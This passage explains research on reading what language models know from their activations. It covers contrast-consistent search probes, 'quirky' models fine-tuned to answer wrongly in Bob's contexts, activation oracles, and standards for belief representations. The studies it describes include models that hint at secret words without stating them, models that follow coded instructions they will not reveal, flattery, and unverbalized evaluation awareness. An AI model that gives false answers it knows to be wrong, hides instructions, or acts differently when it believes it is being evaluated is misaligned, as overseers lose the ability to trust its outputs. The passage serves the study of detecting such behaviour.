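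Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, to mislead the models, lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model still reached 83.8%. The prefix didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a model's outputs are false comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

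Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method does not determine which side of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher accuracy, which requires a little information from labels.

The loss also doesn't distinguish truth from other properties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, and it answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but it may not be linear, and training may not find it.

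Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training does find. They asked the language model Chinchilla whether movie reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word ended the prompt, with 100% accuracy.

Another test added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, to each prompt. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general attitude, almost half of the probes still predicted her opinion on the topic that attitude concerned. These prompts were artificial, and one included the statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the tests don't show how often CCS would fail on ordinary text. But a probe that predicts Alice's opinion has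 the same fault as a human simulator, since it is right only when she is. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from a character's.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to differences that remain after the averages are subtracted. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may be something other than truth.

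### Models that learn to be wrong about Bob's questions

To test whether a probe follows the truth when a model's output doesn't, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning them on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model whose prompt mentions Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

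In the main test, the researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are normally the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn to predict either one, and testing it on Bob's questions shows which it learned.

The researchers scored each probe by the share of a gap that it recovered:

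(AUC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor, 0.53, is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his contexts. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions. When the researchers trained it on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, it recovered 15%. The extra questions made CCS worse, even though the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

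In the later layers, probes sometimes matched the model's false output instead of the truth, so the researchers used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on familiar questions as in the best layer. Developers could apply this rule without correct labels for Bob's questions.

These results support the hope that a reporter trained on easy cases will generalise to harder ones, but the test is easier than the vault problem because fine-tuning had taught the models to give the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The probes' labels also contained no human mistakes, and Bob's errors followed simple rules.

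Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect false outputs without recovering the true answers. They fitted a detector to the probe readings for Alice's easy questions and flagged readings far from the usual pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. It did worse where fine-tuning had hardly changed the answers, so it was probably detecting more than Bob's name. The vault's owners could use such a detector to learn that something is wrong, but not whether the diamond is there.

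### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activations h at the placeholder to

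h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This adds the other model's activations at the same strength as the oracle's own.

The researchers already knew the answers to the training questions. Some questions were about the instructions another model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were about whether a statement was true or a review was positive. The oracle also learned to take the activations for some words and predict the words that came before or after them.

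The tests went well beyond this training. One used a design from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which models hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

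An oracle can fail much as a human simulator does, by reconstructing the text that produced the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. This shortcut is called *text inversion*. The secret word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle must have recovered information from somewhere else. But when the text suggests the answer, a correct reply doesn't show that the oracle found anything more in the activations.

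In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to discourage this shortcut. They had one language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. The label comes from what the model went on to write, so nobody has to know the true state. But an oracle trained this way learns to forecast the model's text, which may be false.

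With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where guessing scores 0. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and report that oracles still invent details frequently. They found two ways to get more out of unreliable answers:

- Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. In a test for flattery, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83.
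- In a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states in words barely predicts whether its answer is right. It also cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

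An oracle's failure to mention tampering is also hard to interpret, because the activations may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

Researchers already use oracles to ask about beliefs directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour the option listed last. They can know whether the model is being evaluated, but that does not give them a label for what it believes.

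### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation that a probe finds in a language model is a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly true on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- *Coherence*: the readings fit together. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, rewording makes no difference, and the method also works for combinations such as "A and B".
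- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any set of settled questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either. They point out that the statements most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as the true ones, and a probe for what most Westerners believe would be a human simulator.

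They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test. In a small known environment, it can be tested by comparing the model's belief with the exact belief calculated from the evidence. For example, after a misleading "left" reading in the two-door game, the exact belief in the left door is 0.8, even though the object is on the right. No comparable calculation exists for most questions people ask language models.

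CCS does poorly by these standards. It trains for one part of coherence, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that it was not robust when they rephrased sentences with negations. Its directions transferred between some tasks, which is evidence of uniformity, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the directions also changed with unimportant details of the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues' probes did much better on accuracy. They also worked in both Alice's and Bob's contexts, but each model answered only one set of questions, so the main results do not test uniformity across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities.

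Whether those models used the true answers probably depends on the task. Bob's mistake in addition is defined by the true sum, so a model can use the correct sum to reproduce it. In another set of questions, about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers whether it is in the eastern one. The model doesn't need the true answer for this, yet the best probe recovered 92% of the gap. The model contained information about the true answer but may not have used it to produce Bob's answers.

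Oracles are the most promising of these methods for uniformity because one oracle can take questions on any subject, although blind spots limit this. They are incoherent when they answer "No" to both a question and its opposite. Even a correct answer does not show whether the examined model uses the information.

The standard of use is also the most likely to separate a direct translator from a human simulator. In the ripped-screen example, researchers could shift the predictor's activations until the reporter's answer changed from "gone" to "safe". If the reporter reads the variable that the predictor uses, the predictor should then forecast a diamond behind the screen when the screen rips. If the reporter reads only what people would conclude before the rip, the forecast may still show an empty pedestal.

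This test requires researchers to know what should follow from the altered belief. They know this for grammar. If they change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, "are" should become "is". Herrmann and Levinstein note that beliefs are harder to test this way, because a model trying to inform and one trying to deceive would produce different outputs from the same true belief. In the vault example, researchers would also have to know how the theft should affect later observations, and they may not know this if they cannot follow the plan.
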